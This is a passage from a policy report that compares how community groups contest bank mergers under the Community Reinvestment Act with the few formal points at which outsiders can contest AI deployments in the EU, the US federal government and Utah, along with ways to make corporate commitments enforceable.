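The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, goes further. A court decision gave listeners the right to oppose a license, and they can do so by petitioning the FCC to deny a station's application. Anyone who wants to withdraw a petition must ask for the FCC's approval, swear that they have received no more than their "legitimate and prudent expenses," and itemize those expenses (47 CFR § 73.3588).

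The station can still promise better programming or fairer hiring if the petitioner withdraws, but the petitioner may not profit from the promise, for example by charging a fee to run the new program. A companion rule, section 73.3589, forbids payments to someone who only threatens to file.

This rule directly addresses side payments and makes it unprofitable to file an objection only for money. A group can still use delay to win concessions that the facts do not justify, as long as somebody else benefits from them. The rule also does not restrict a station's ordinary donations to groups that support it.

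Applying the same limit to banks would have drawbacks. A bank could not pay the objector for counseling, even if no other local organization could do the work as well. Objectors would also find it harder to pay for monitoring after the settlement, since they could recover only the expenses of the objection itself.

Reimbursement also encourages groups to settle. In the example, the group recovers its $20,000 if it reaches a deal with the bank, but if it finds the terms inadequate and continues to the end, it bears the whole cost, even if the regulator adopts its argument.

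### The 2026 proposal on grants

The OCC and the FDIC have proposed that a grant count toward a bank's CRA rating only if the recipient uses it directly for a community development project or program. For banks with more than $10 billion in assets, recipients' overhead also could not exceed 15 percent, according to the OCC bulletin. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that banks would need supporting documents from the organizations they fund.

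The agencies said the changes would keep grants from being "diverted to activist causes or consumed by excessive operating costs" (Sweet, 2026, *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend*). Revell (2026), in *Trump regulators propose overhaul of 'weaponized' Community Reinvestment Act*, describes the agencies as trying to stop the rules from funding activist groups. Supporters can argue that a bank should not get credit for helping the poor when much of its grant pays for an organization's office or political campaigns.

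NCRC's Jesse Van Tol told Sweet that the regulators were politicizing grants and that he expected activity in rural areas to drop significantly. The proposal would discourage grants to national organizations such as NCRC, so NCRC has a direct interest in the outcome. But concern extends beyond recipients. Sanneh (2026) reports in *CRA proposal may strain banks' relationships with nonprofits* that banks could respond by limiting their grants.

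The overhead limit could exclude ordinary charities. *What the OCC and FDIC CRA Grant Proposal Could Mean* (2026), published by the compliance software vendor RiskExec, describes an example from the agencies' notice. An organization used a grant for homeownership counseling and health care for homeless people, and spent about 25 percent of it on internal expenses. The grant earned CRA credit under the current rules but would earn a large bank none under the proposal.

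RiskExec also found that the agencies describe the limit in two ways. The notice seems to apply it to each grant, but the OCC bulletin seems to apply it to the recipient's total overhead. If a charity spends 10 percent of a bank's grant on overhead but 22 percent of its total budget, the grant would qualify under the first reading but not the second. Small organizations may also struggle to produce the required records, which could shift money toward larger ones.

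The proposal does not target bought negotiators well. It would treat a food bank that has never commented on a merger the same as a group that has just withdrawn an objection. A bank could still pay an objector any amount if it gave up CRA credit, and a merger worth hundreds of millions of dollars might justify that.

The proposal would also leave largely untouched the kind of support seen in the KeyBank case, where nonprofits cited money for their programs. That money could pass the direct-use test. General operating support would be harder to qualify, but it can pay for the research that lets a group challenge a bank's record. The proposal could therefore make groups less dependent on banks for their overhead while making independent work harder.

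The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, so the overhead limit would apply to a national bank with $15 billion in assets but not to a state bank of the same size that the Federal Reserve supervises.

The agencies do not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. House Democrats asked for more time to comment on the document, which is more than 400 pages long (Sanneh, 2026, *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite*). On October 13, the day comments were due, the environmental advocacy group Ceres urged the agencies to withdraw the proposal until they had studied its effects on lower-income communities (Ceres, 2026, *Comment in Opposition to OCC and FDIC Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*).

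### Paying for independence

Regulators can't determine from any of the three rules whether the people writing in support of a merger depend on the bank. They could require every organization that comments, on either side, to state how much it has received from the applicant in recent years and whether it expects more. This would cost little and would have helped regulators interpret the KeyBank letters. Regulators would also need to ask who authorized each organization to negotiate and whether affected people had seen the terms, because funding disclosures don't show whom an organization represents.

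Groups that refuse the applicant's money still have to pay for lawyers and data. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that legal rights are of little use to weaker parties without resources, and that the state can pay for technical advisers. But public funding makes groups dependent on the government, which can cut funding to those whose views it dislikes.

*Tripartism* discusses Philippe Schmitter's proposal to give every citizen vouchers to assign to organizations, which the government would redeem for cash. This would give officials less control over which groups survived. But the money would tend to go to organizations that were already well known, and a few thousand people facing the loss of their last local branch might have no such organization.

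## Making commitments enforceable after approval

A community benefits agreement usually runs for five years, but the objector's leverage comes from the pending application and ends when the regulator approves it. In the earlier example, the acquiring bank would pay up to $53 million to settle an objection, and its agreement would cost about $40 million over five years. Once the merger closes, settling no longer saves time or reduces risk, so under the formula the most the bank would pay is zero. It could then save about $8 million a year by returning to its old level of lending and grants.

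A bank may still keep its promise after approval, because the new loans may be profitable and breaking the promise could bring bad publicity or make community groups harder to satisfy the next time it wants to merge. A bank that expects to apply again soon has the most reason to worry about this. A group that feels cheated can't easily get the approval reopened. The Federal Reserve (2025) approved Capital One's purchase of Discover and, 24 days later, denied a request to reconsider.

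### What regulators will enforce

The OCC's *CRA Decision #177* (2016), which approved KeyBank's merger with First Niagara, describes KeyBank's $16.5 billion community plan at length but adds that the OCC "does not monitor nor enforce such agreements".

Commenters on the Capital One merger asked the Federal Reserve Board to make the bank publish the terms of its agreement, and asked the Board and the OCC to monitor and enforce them. The Board replied, as it has since at least 1994, that the CRA does not require such agreements.

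Congress did not assign enforcement to the agencies either. The 1999 disclosure law states that nothing in it authorizes an agency to enforce the agreements it covers (govinfo). But agencies can write similar terms into their own approvals, and sometimes have. ANHD (2022), a coalition of New York community groups, cites two OCC approvals that required plans for community lending, for Valley National in 2014 and Sterling National in 2015. In a third case, the FDIC required Investors Bank to improve its lending and marketing to minority borrowers.

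ANHD credits the Valley and Sterling plans with new products and investments but acknowledges that they did not prevent branch closures. It lists Sterling among the banks that have stopped lending on one- to four-family homes.

Regulators have some good reasons to stay out of private agreements. If they enforced every agreement, a group that a bank had chosen to negotiate with could write rules that public officials would have to enforce. Banks would probably also promise less if they faced penalties for targets they missed because of a recession.

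Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told an NCRC audience in 2024 that community organizations lack the authority to adequately enforce their agreements with banks (*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*). He said some banks had allegedly flouted their agreements as soon as they won approval, but did not name any. He also argued that groups have limited leverage if banks know the convenience and needs test will not block a merger.

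Chopra supported a proposed FDIC policy under which some of a bank's commitments could become formal conditions of approval. But he warned against relying on temporary pledges to offset harm that might last longer. The FDIC adopted the policy later that year and rescinded it in 2025.

### The threat of refusal

A bank might keep its promises if it feared that regulators would refuse its next application, but regulators very rarely refuse one outright. The Federal Reserve completed work on 2,501 applications of all kinds from 2023 to 2025 and denied two. Applicants withdrew another 151. For mergers and acquisitions, the Federal Reserve lists 340 approvals, 42 withdrawals and no denials.

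Some withdrawals are refusals in practice. Staff may warn an applicant that they will not recommend approval, and the applicant can then withdraw instead of waiting for a public denial. Other applicants withdraw for unrelated reasons, such as a disagreement between the merging banks. The Federal Reserve's figures do not separate these cases, so the true number of refusals could be anywhere from 2 to 153. The figures also do not show how many withdrawals were related to community lending.

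The other two agencies have a similar record. ANHD counted 736 merger applications to the FDIC and the OCC from 2018 to 2021. The agencies approved 679 and denied none, and applicants withdrew 23.

A bank can withdraw a merger application from one regulator and pursue the same merger through another. New York Community Bank negotiated a community benefits agreement with NCRC and ANHD while seeking to buy Flagstar Bank. When the FDIC did not reach a decision, the bank withdrew its application and applied to the OCC instead. ANHD supported the agreement but objected to the switch, which would also take the bank out of New York State's supervision.

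Banks have little to fear from CRA examinations either. Every month, the FDIC publishes the ratings of state banks it supervises. Three of the 58 banks on its September 2025 list failed, according to Reg Report's *Three banks ‘outstanding,’ three others ‘need improvement,’ FDIC says* (2025), and two of 59 failed in December, according to Orrick's *FDIC issues list of banks examined for CRA compliance* (2026). Every bank passed in August and November, according to Orrick's *FDIC Releases August 2025 CRA Performance Evaluations* (2025) and *FDIC releases list of CRA evaluations conducted in November 2025* (2026). Over those four months, 221 of 226 banks (98 percent) passed. These lists exclude national banks, which the OCC examines, so they omit most of the largest banks that sign agreements.

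A passing grade also makes it harder to object to the bank's next merger. In its January 2026 order on Fifth Third, the Federal Reserve called the latest CRA evaluation "a particularly important consideration". The latest evaluation may be years old. When the Federal Reserve approved KeyBank's merger with First Niagara in July 2016, KeyBank's latest published evaluation was almost five years old, and First Niagara's dated from March 2007. The OCC had largely finished a newer evaluation of First Niagara but had not released it.

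An alleged breach of an earlier agreement may carry little weight when a company seeks a later approval. Some commenters told the Board that Capital One had not fully carried out a community plan from a previous acquisition. The Board mentioned the allegation in its order, did not say whether it was true, and approved the merger.

### What happened to KeyBank's plan

KeyBank and NCRC announced their agreement in March 2016. KeyBank promised $5 billion in mortgages for lower-income borrowers and communities over five years starting in 2017. It also promised $2.5 billion in loans to small businesses and farms, $8.8 billion in community development loans and investments, and $175 million in philanthropy. An advisory council would meet at least twice a year to follow its progress.

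John Taylor, then NCRC's president, contrasted the agreement with other banks' recent pledges, some of which had no system for evaluating success. KeyBank extended the plan in 2021 with another $23.5 billion, according to Buffalo News' *Reflecting on Key-First Niagara deal, a decade later* (2025).

The following year, NCRC's *Redlined* accused the bank of breaking its word. KeyBank had promised that its mortgage lending to lower-income borrowers and communities would be "at or above its peers". NCRC found that the share of KeyBank's home purchase loans going to lower-income borrowers fell by double-digit percentages between 2018 and 2021, as Banking Dive reported. It also found that in 2021 KeyBank made a smaller share of its mortgages to Black borrowers than any other top-50 lender did.

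KeyBank disputed NCRC's findings, and by its own count it had far exceeded the original plan's total. It could have met its dollar target even if NCRC was right about the share of its loans that went to lower-income borrowers. If a bank doubles its mortgages from 10,000 to 20,000, and those to lower-income borrowers rise from 2,000 to 3,000, the lower-income share falls from 20 to 15 percent.

Proving NCRC's most striking finding, which concerned race, would not by itself have proved that KeyBank broke its promise to equal its peers, because that promise concerned borrowers' incomes.

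NCRC had no direct way to make KeyBank comply. *When Regulators Overhaul Bank Merger Rules, They Should Heed Key Lessons*, by two NCRC advisers, says the group's members have no "hard-power accountability tools" and can only blow the whistle. NCRC and KeyBank had been discussing an expanded $40 billion plan, but the talks collapsed in December 2022. The two sides could not agree on certain goals for lending to people of color, according to National Mortgage News' *Community groups seek investigation of KeyBank over alleged redlining*. KeyBank said it would go ahead with an expanded plan anyway (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

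In March 2023, NCRC and 80 local organizations asked the Federal Reserve and the OCC to lower KeyBank's CRA rating, investigate it for redlining and check the accuracy of its data, according to Crowell (2023). They also asked the regulators to examine whether the bank had kept its public commitments, including those on jobs. In May, KeyBank agreed to let the law firm Covington & Burling assess its effect on racial equity.

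The dispute ended in a private settlement in 2024. KeyBank agreed to provide $17 million for grants, down payment assistance and other help for minority and underserved communities. The bank and NCRC would each decide how to spend half. KeyBank also agreed to pay $8 million to support NCRC's mission. It still disputed NCRC's reports, and neither regulator appears to have taken public action over the plan.

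The communities got something from the settlement, since $17 million in grants and other aid may be worth more to them than a much larger sum in ordinary loans. But almost a third of the settlement money, $8 million, went to NCRC, which had made the complaint. NCRC could use the money to monitor other banks, but the payment also gave it a financial reason to settle. The public never got an independent ruling on whether KeyBank had kept its promises.

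### An enforceable promise in the same merger

KeyBank's parent company, KeyCorp, made another promise that regulators could enforce. KeyBank and First Niagara were two of the three largest banks in Buffalo, so KeyCorp agreed to sell 18 First Niagara branches there to preserve competition. The Federal Reserve's *Legal Developments* (2016) sets out the terms:

- KeyCorp had to sign a sales contract with a suitable buyer before completing the merger.
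- It then had 180 days to complete the sale.
- If it missed the deadline, an independent trustee would take over the unsold branches and sell them without regard to price.

The Justice Department required the companies to accept these commitments as a condition of any Federal Reserve approval. The Board's order made them legally enforceable. By contrast, the Board described the community plan as part of KeyCorp's response to its critics and did not list it as a condition.

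The OCC also imposed conditions when it approved the merger of the two banks. KeyBank had to complete the remedies that the OCC had ordered for First Niagara customers harmed by deceptive overdraft practices. A regulator could therefore enforce what those customers were owed, but not what the community plan promised borrowers.

A branch sale is easier to enforce than a lending target because anyone can see whether it has happened. But some promises in the community plan were just as easy to check. KeyBank said it would open a branch in a lower-income part of East Buffalo and keep open four others it had planned to close. The Board could have set a deadline for these promises and made them conditions too.

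### Ways to bind a firm

Regulators and community groups can use several devices to hold a firm to its word:

| Device | Who can act | How fast | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | The groups that signed it | Months or years if they have to sue | The terms are vague, or the groups cannot afford a lawsuit |
| Condition in the approval order | The regulator | Depends on when it notices and chooses to act | The regulator does not check or loses interest |
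| Staged approval | The regulator | At the next stage, which the firm cannot begin without permission | The firm already has most of what it wanted |
| Public reporting against a baseline | Anyone who reads the figures | Usually once a year | Bad figures carry no penalty |
| Bond or escrow | An independent trustee | Possibly within weeks of a missed target | The sum is too small, or the parties dispute the result |
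| Right for named groups to sue | Those groups | Months or years, unless a court grants an urgent order | The groups lack money or settle for their own benefit |

**Private contract.** A bank's published "plan" may not be a contract. Even if it is, a court has to decide what the bank owes for breaking it. If the bank makes 500 fewer mortgages than it promised, the group that signed has lost no money, and nobody can identify the 500 people who would have received the loans. To avoid this problem, the contract can specify a remedy, such as making up the missing loans the next year or paying a fixed sum into a local loan fund.

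**A condition in the approval order** gives the promise the strongest legal backing, because regulators can issue orders and impose fines. The Federal Reserve fined Discover $100 million under the same enforcement statute for misclassifying credit cards. But the misconduct began in 2007 and the fine came in 2025, so even a powerful regulator may act very late. A condition therefore needs a deadline and regular reports to the regulator.

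Under **staged approval**, the regulator lets the firm take one step and withholds permission for the next until the firm has kept its early promises. This preserves some leverage, but only if the later step is valuable to the firm. In the KeyBank merger, the parent companies combined on August 1, 2016, and the OCC approved the merger of their banks on September 22. By then the banks already had the same owner, so the OCC concluded that merging them would not affect competition.

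Suppose the buyer in the earlier example could get only half of its $200 million in annual savings before a second approval. A 60-day delay in that approval would cost it about $16 million ($100 million × 60/365), twice what it could save in a year by ignoring its agreement. But requiring a second approval would also leave customers and employees uncertain for longer and delay the benefits of a useful merger.

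NCRC's advisers suggest a related approach, in which regulators would give conditional approval and monitor the bank's performance. If the bank fell short, regulators could take back executives' pay or restrict the bank's access to the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

**Public reporting against a baseline.** Reports are most useful if the parties choose the measures before approval. For mortgages, these should include the number of loans, the share going to the intended borrowers, and a comparison with other lenders. NCRC's report on KeyBank traced the decline back to 2018, but it was published in November 2022, after the original five-year plan had ended. A required annual comparison could have exposed the problem while KeyBank still had time to correct it. Without such a requirement, the public may learn little. Three months after regulators approved the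 Discover purchase, Banking Dive's *Capital One delivers few details on $265B community plan* (2025) reported that information about the plan was still sparse.

**Bond or escrow.** The firm sets money aside before approval and loses some of it if it misses a target. The amount at stake has to outweigh what the firm would gain by breaking its promise:

minimum amount at stake = saving from breaking the promise ÷ probability of losing the money

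If breaking its commitment would save the bank $8 million a year and carry an 80 percent chance of losing the bond, the bond would have to put at least $10 million a year at stake. A trustee could return each year's share once an independent auditor confirmed that the bank had met its target. The target should allow for changes in the whole market, or the bank could lose the money because interest rates rose and fewer people wanted mortgages. A bond also ties up money, which is a heavier burden for a small firm.

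**A right for named groups to sue** would let them act when the regulator will not. But federal courts require a concrete injury, so Congress cannot give every objector access to them. An agreement could avoid that obstacle by sending disputes to an arbitrator. Groups would still need money to bring a case, and the firm could pay them to drop it. Requiring a regulator or judge to approve any settlement would reduce that risk, much as the broadcasting rule does for withdrawn objections.

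These devices can also work together. For KeyBank's mortgage promise, the approval order could have specified how to compare the bank with other lenders, required it to report results annually and placed money in escrow. If KeyBank had fallen behind in 2018, the trustee could have paid part of that money into a loan fund the following year, without waiting for NCRC to win a public dispute.

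## Finding the point at which an AI deployment can be contested

Community groups could bargain with KeyBank because it needed permission to merge. Most AI deployments have no such approval point. A developer can usually release a model, and an employer can usually start using it, without asking any authority.

The table compares the bank merger procedure with the main AI arrangements in Europe and the United States.

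| | Is there an approval point? | Who decides? | What can an outsider file? | Must anyone answer? | Does filing stop the clock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank merger | Yes | Bank regulators | A CRA protest | The regulator must consider it if it is substantive | No, but it can lengthen the review |
| EU rules on AI for hiring, credit and welfare | Rarely | Usually the developer, which checks its own system | A complaint to a regulator | The regulator must take it into account but need not report back | No |
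| US review of the most capable models | Not in law, but arguably in practice | The White House and federal agencies | Nothing specific | No | No |
| Utah's trial of AI prescribing | Yes | The state | Nothing specific | No | No |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | No | The company | Nothing specific | No | No |

None of the AI arrangements combines an approval point with a formal right to object.

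### How Europe checks high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit and deciding who receives welfare benefits, and AI that serves a safety function in products such as medical devices.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. For almost all the listed uses, the developer does this itself and signs a declaration. A company that makes hiring software can therefore start selling it without a regulator's permission.

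Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks products against EU rules. Among the listed uses, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The amendments also make the European Commission responsible for checking certain systems before they go on sale.

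These certificates are approval points, but the Act gives the public no comment period in which to oppose one. It requires that notified bodies' decisions be open to appeal but does not specify who may appeal.

### The rights assessment and access to documents

Article 27 of the Act requires some organizations, before they first use a high-risk system, to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software does not have to make this assessment.

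The assessment must cover:

- how, for how long and how often the organization will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how human staff will oversee it
- what the organization will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

A city that wants to use AI to flag welfare claims for fraud checks would have to describe the risk of wrongly flagging people such as claimants with irregular earnings. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but would not have to wait for a reply. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, suggests that organizations could involve representatives of the affected groups, though Article 27 does not require this.

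The claimants could still benefit from the assessment. Public authorities must enter a summary of it in an EU database, which is mostly public except for entries on policing, migration and border control. If the city admitted a risk in its assessment and did nothing about it, a claimants' group would have better evidence than most outsiders can obtain.

Article 77 gives stronger powers to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. When their work requires it, these bodies can obtain the documents that the Act requires for a listed high-risk use. If the documents do not show whether someone has violated people's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organize a test of the system.

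Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies have to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. The European Union also clarified that these bodies keep any power other laws give them to demand information directly from a company.

Article 77 may be the most useful part of the Act for an outsider. A rejected job applicant who cannot inspect the employer's system can take the case to an equality body that has the power to do so. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party to see everything the regulator sees. Article 77 partly achieves this, but the third party is a public body that chooses which cases to pursue, and the article does not allow that body to suspend the system.

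### The right to complain

Any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the complainant does not need a specific interest in the case. That makes it much easier to complain about an AI system in Europe than to challenge a bank merger in an American court.

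The authority's duties are limited. Complaints "shall be taken into account" in its surveillance work, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, and it handles them under its own procedures. If it investigates and finds a violation, it can order the company to correct the system or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days. But it may decide not to investigate, and the system stays in use in the meantime.

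Civil society groups criticize the complaint right as too weak. In a 2021 statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, European Digital Rights and more than 100 other organizations asked that people have a right to an effective remedy and that public interest groups be able to bring complaints. The final law lets such groups complain but does not guarantee them a decision.

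The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows what a stronger right looks like:

| | Complaint under the GDPR | Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the authority report back? | Yes, on the progress and outcome | The Act does not require it |
| What if the authority does nothing? | The complainant can go to court after three months | The Act provides no specific remedy |
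| Can a nonprofit act for someone else? | Yes, with that person's mandate | It can complain in its own name, but the Act has no rule on representation |

The European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the lawmakers' defense, which is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems harm, and the complaint right adds to them. For example, someone whom a hiring system rejects because of her sex can sue under discrimination law. The Act also extends an EU directive to cover its own rules, so approved consumer organizations can sue companies on consumers' behalf, and a court can order a company to stop the practice.

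That answer is stronger for consumers than for others. An asylum seeker or a welfare claimant is not usually acting as a consumer. A person must also suspect discrimination before she can claim it, which is hard if she does not know how the system compared her with other applicants.

The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, such as a chatbot built on its maker's own model. If a national regulator asks it to act against one of these systems, the AI Office should say within four months whether it will. Members of the public who complain have no comparable deadline. For general-purpose models themselves, the Act gives companies that build on a model an express right to complain, but gives no such right to people the model affects.

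The AI Office can also make a company's commitments binding as part of an investigation. That would solve the enforcement problem that NCRC faced with KeyBank. But the company would be bargaining with the AI Office, which could accept terms that the complainants considered inadequate.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person who receives a decision the right to ask the organization behind it to explain clearly what part AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the organization relied on a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.

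Suppose a bank refuses a loan and explains that its AI gave the applicant a low score, mainly because she had changed jobs twice in a year. She can correct a mistake in her records, or use the explanation as evidence in a complaint. The explanation does not oblige the bank to reconsider, and it comes after the deployment has affected her. It also concerns only one decision, so she would need to see many applicants' explanations to find out whether the system treats a group unfairly.

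### What applies after the 2026 amendments

The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the new date is December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, as Mondaq reports. For AI in regulated products it is August 2, 2028. This leaves the four rights in different positions:

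| Provision | Applies from | Practical effect in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights assessment (27) | December 2, 2027 | Nobody has to carry one out yet |
| Access for rights bodies (77) | August 2, 2026 | The power exists, but companies do not yet have to produce most of the relevant documents |
| Complaint (85) | August 2, 2026 | People can complain about breaches of rules already in force, such as the bans on certain uses of AI |
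| Explanation (86) | August 2, 2026 | Probably little, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet |

The delay may last longer for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules will not cover a system put on sale before the new date unless its developer later changes the design significantly. The European Union clarified that the developer can keep selling new units of the same model. A vendor that releases its hiring software in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years by making no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline instead of an open-ended exemption.

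An objector in Europe can therefore do little about a typical high-risk system before 2028. A complaint that a company is using a banned practice has better prospects, since the bans already apply and carry the Act's highest fines.

### The voluntary American framework

The United States has no general law that requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking.

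The order sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
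4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The developer takes part voluntarily. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models and creates no right enforceable against the government. A hospital that feared attacks by hackers using a new model could write to the White House, but nobody would have to consider the letter, and the hospital could not get a court to enforce the order.

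### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Anthropic had launched Fable only three days earlier, and that the dispute concerned a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, after 19 days.

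The legal basis is doubtful. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But the model's future answers did not exist yet, and the department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. In May 2025, the administration had also rescinded a rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

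Anyone who wanted to contest the action would have had trouble finding a forum, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual procedures for public comment and court review. Customers who had begun to rely on the models were also affected outsiders, and they had no say in the withdrawal.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report about a jailbreak from Amazon, an outside company, seems to have prompted the government to act. The article criticizes the decision as arbitrary because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for withdrawing a model. If the article is right, a large company could get a model withdrawn within days, while ordinary members of the public have no procedure for requesting a withdrawal.

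### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and had made the argument earlier in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, but after June 12 every developer knew what might happen if it refused a government request.

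The next major release supports this view. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

The other side can point out that the order explicitly rejects licensing and that OpenAI agreed to the request. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would immediately stop an attempt. But a court can act only if somebody sues. OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad release, and a developer in that position may well prefer a short delay to suing a government that could restrict its next model.

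In practice, the request amounts to an approval requirement if a developer cannot decline it and still release its model on schedule. After the action against Anthropic, a cautious company would probably assume that it could not. In that sense the United States has an approval point, but it lacks the public procedure that a bank's critics can use. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and objects mainly to its doing so without public rules or court review.

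### What the secrecy means for outsiders

The government finished the framework around August 1 and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

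The government produced 132 pages in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", in the words of Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 it refused to release the central documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list of what it withheld:

- the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31
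- a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to receive a model early

The earliest of these messages is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release. The messages show that the government was clearing individual customers for access weeks before it finished the framework. The list does not include the names of the companies that received them.

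The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact hacking tests could help a developer train its model to pass them, and a list of partners could show attackers which organizations had early access. These reasons are weaker for withholding the basic procedure, such as who decides, how long a review takes and whether a company can appeal.

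Unlike a bank's critics, someone worried about a new AI model does not know when the government is reviewing it, what would count as a relevant objection or whom to send it to. The decision may already have been made by the time the model's release becomes public. A successful records lawsuit would reveal the rules but would not give anyone a right to use them. Outsiders can still try to sue the developers directly, as four nonprofits did when they asked a court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*).

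### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah has a much clearer approval point, though for a very narrow use. In a state-approved trial that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

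The physicians' supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

This limits the harm from an early mistake. Suppose the AI makes a serious error with one patient in 200, and the physician always notices it. The chance of finding at least one such error is 39 percent in the first 100 patients and 92 percent in the first 500. But if the error affects only one patient in 2,000, the chance of finding it in the first 500 is 22 percent, so a weekly sample could miss it for a long time.

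Patients and pharmacists might notice problems that the physicians miss, such as a bad reaction that appears weeks later. Two natural times to hear from them are just before the trial's 101st patient and just before its 501st. But the published terms tie each change of stage to the number of patients, not to a new decision by the state. If the company needed the state's permission to move to the next stage, an objector with evidence of harm could ask the state to withhold it, and the company would have a reason to fix the problem first.

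The small scale also makes an objection less urgent than one to a system that prescribed opioids or insulin. A long hearing over a list of acne creams could cost more than it saved, and would delay treatment for patients who might go untreated without the system.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have begun to give outsiders a close view of their work, though no law requires it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

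OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

These evaluators can learn far more than a CRA objector can. They may find a dangerous flaw that the public would have missed, and the company can fix it before release without a public dispute.

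Bank examiners have more power than METR's staff because they work for a regulator that can issue orders and refuse a merger. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company agreed to let them in, and they cannot block a release. They also have reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since they could lose their access if the relationship broke down. The right to publish without a veto offers some protection against this pressure.

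Evaluators also do not represent the people a model affects. An evaluator may report that a model could help hackers, but it has no mandate to negotiate free security upgrades for rural hospitals or an appeal process for rejected job applicants. Those groups could use the published findings in their own campaigns if the report comes out in time. If OpenAI obtained a month's delay in publication and released the model in the meantime, the groups would learn of the danger only after the model was in use.

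## AI disputes in which outsiders used formal rights

AI laws give outsiders few ways to contest a deployment, but older laws sometimes provide one. A driverless taxi company needs a permit to charge fares, a charity that wants to give up control of its business has to satisfy state officials, and a data center needs land with the right zoning. Outsiders have used all three requirements against AI projects.

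### Driverless taxis in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a taxi may operate without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company running it may charge passengers.

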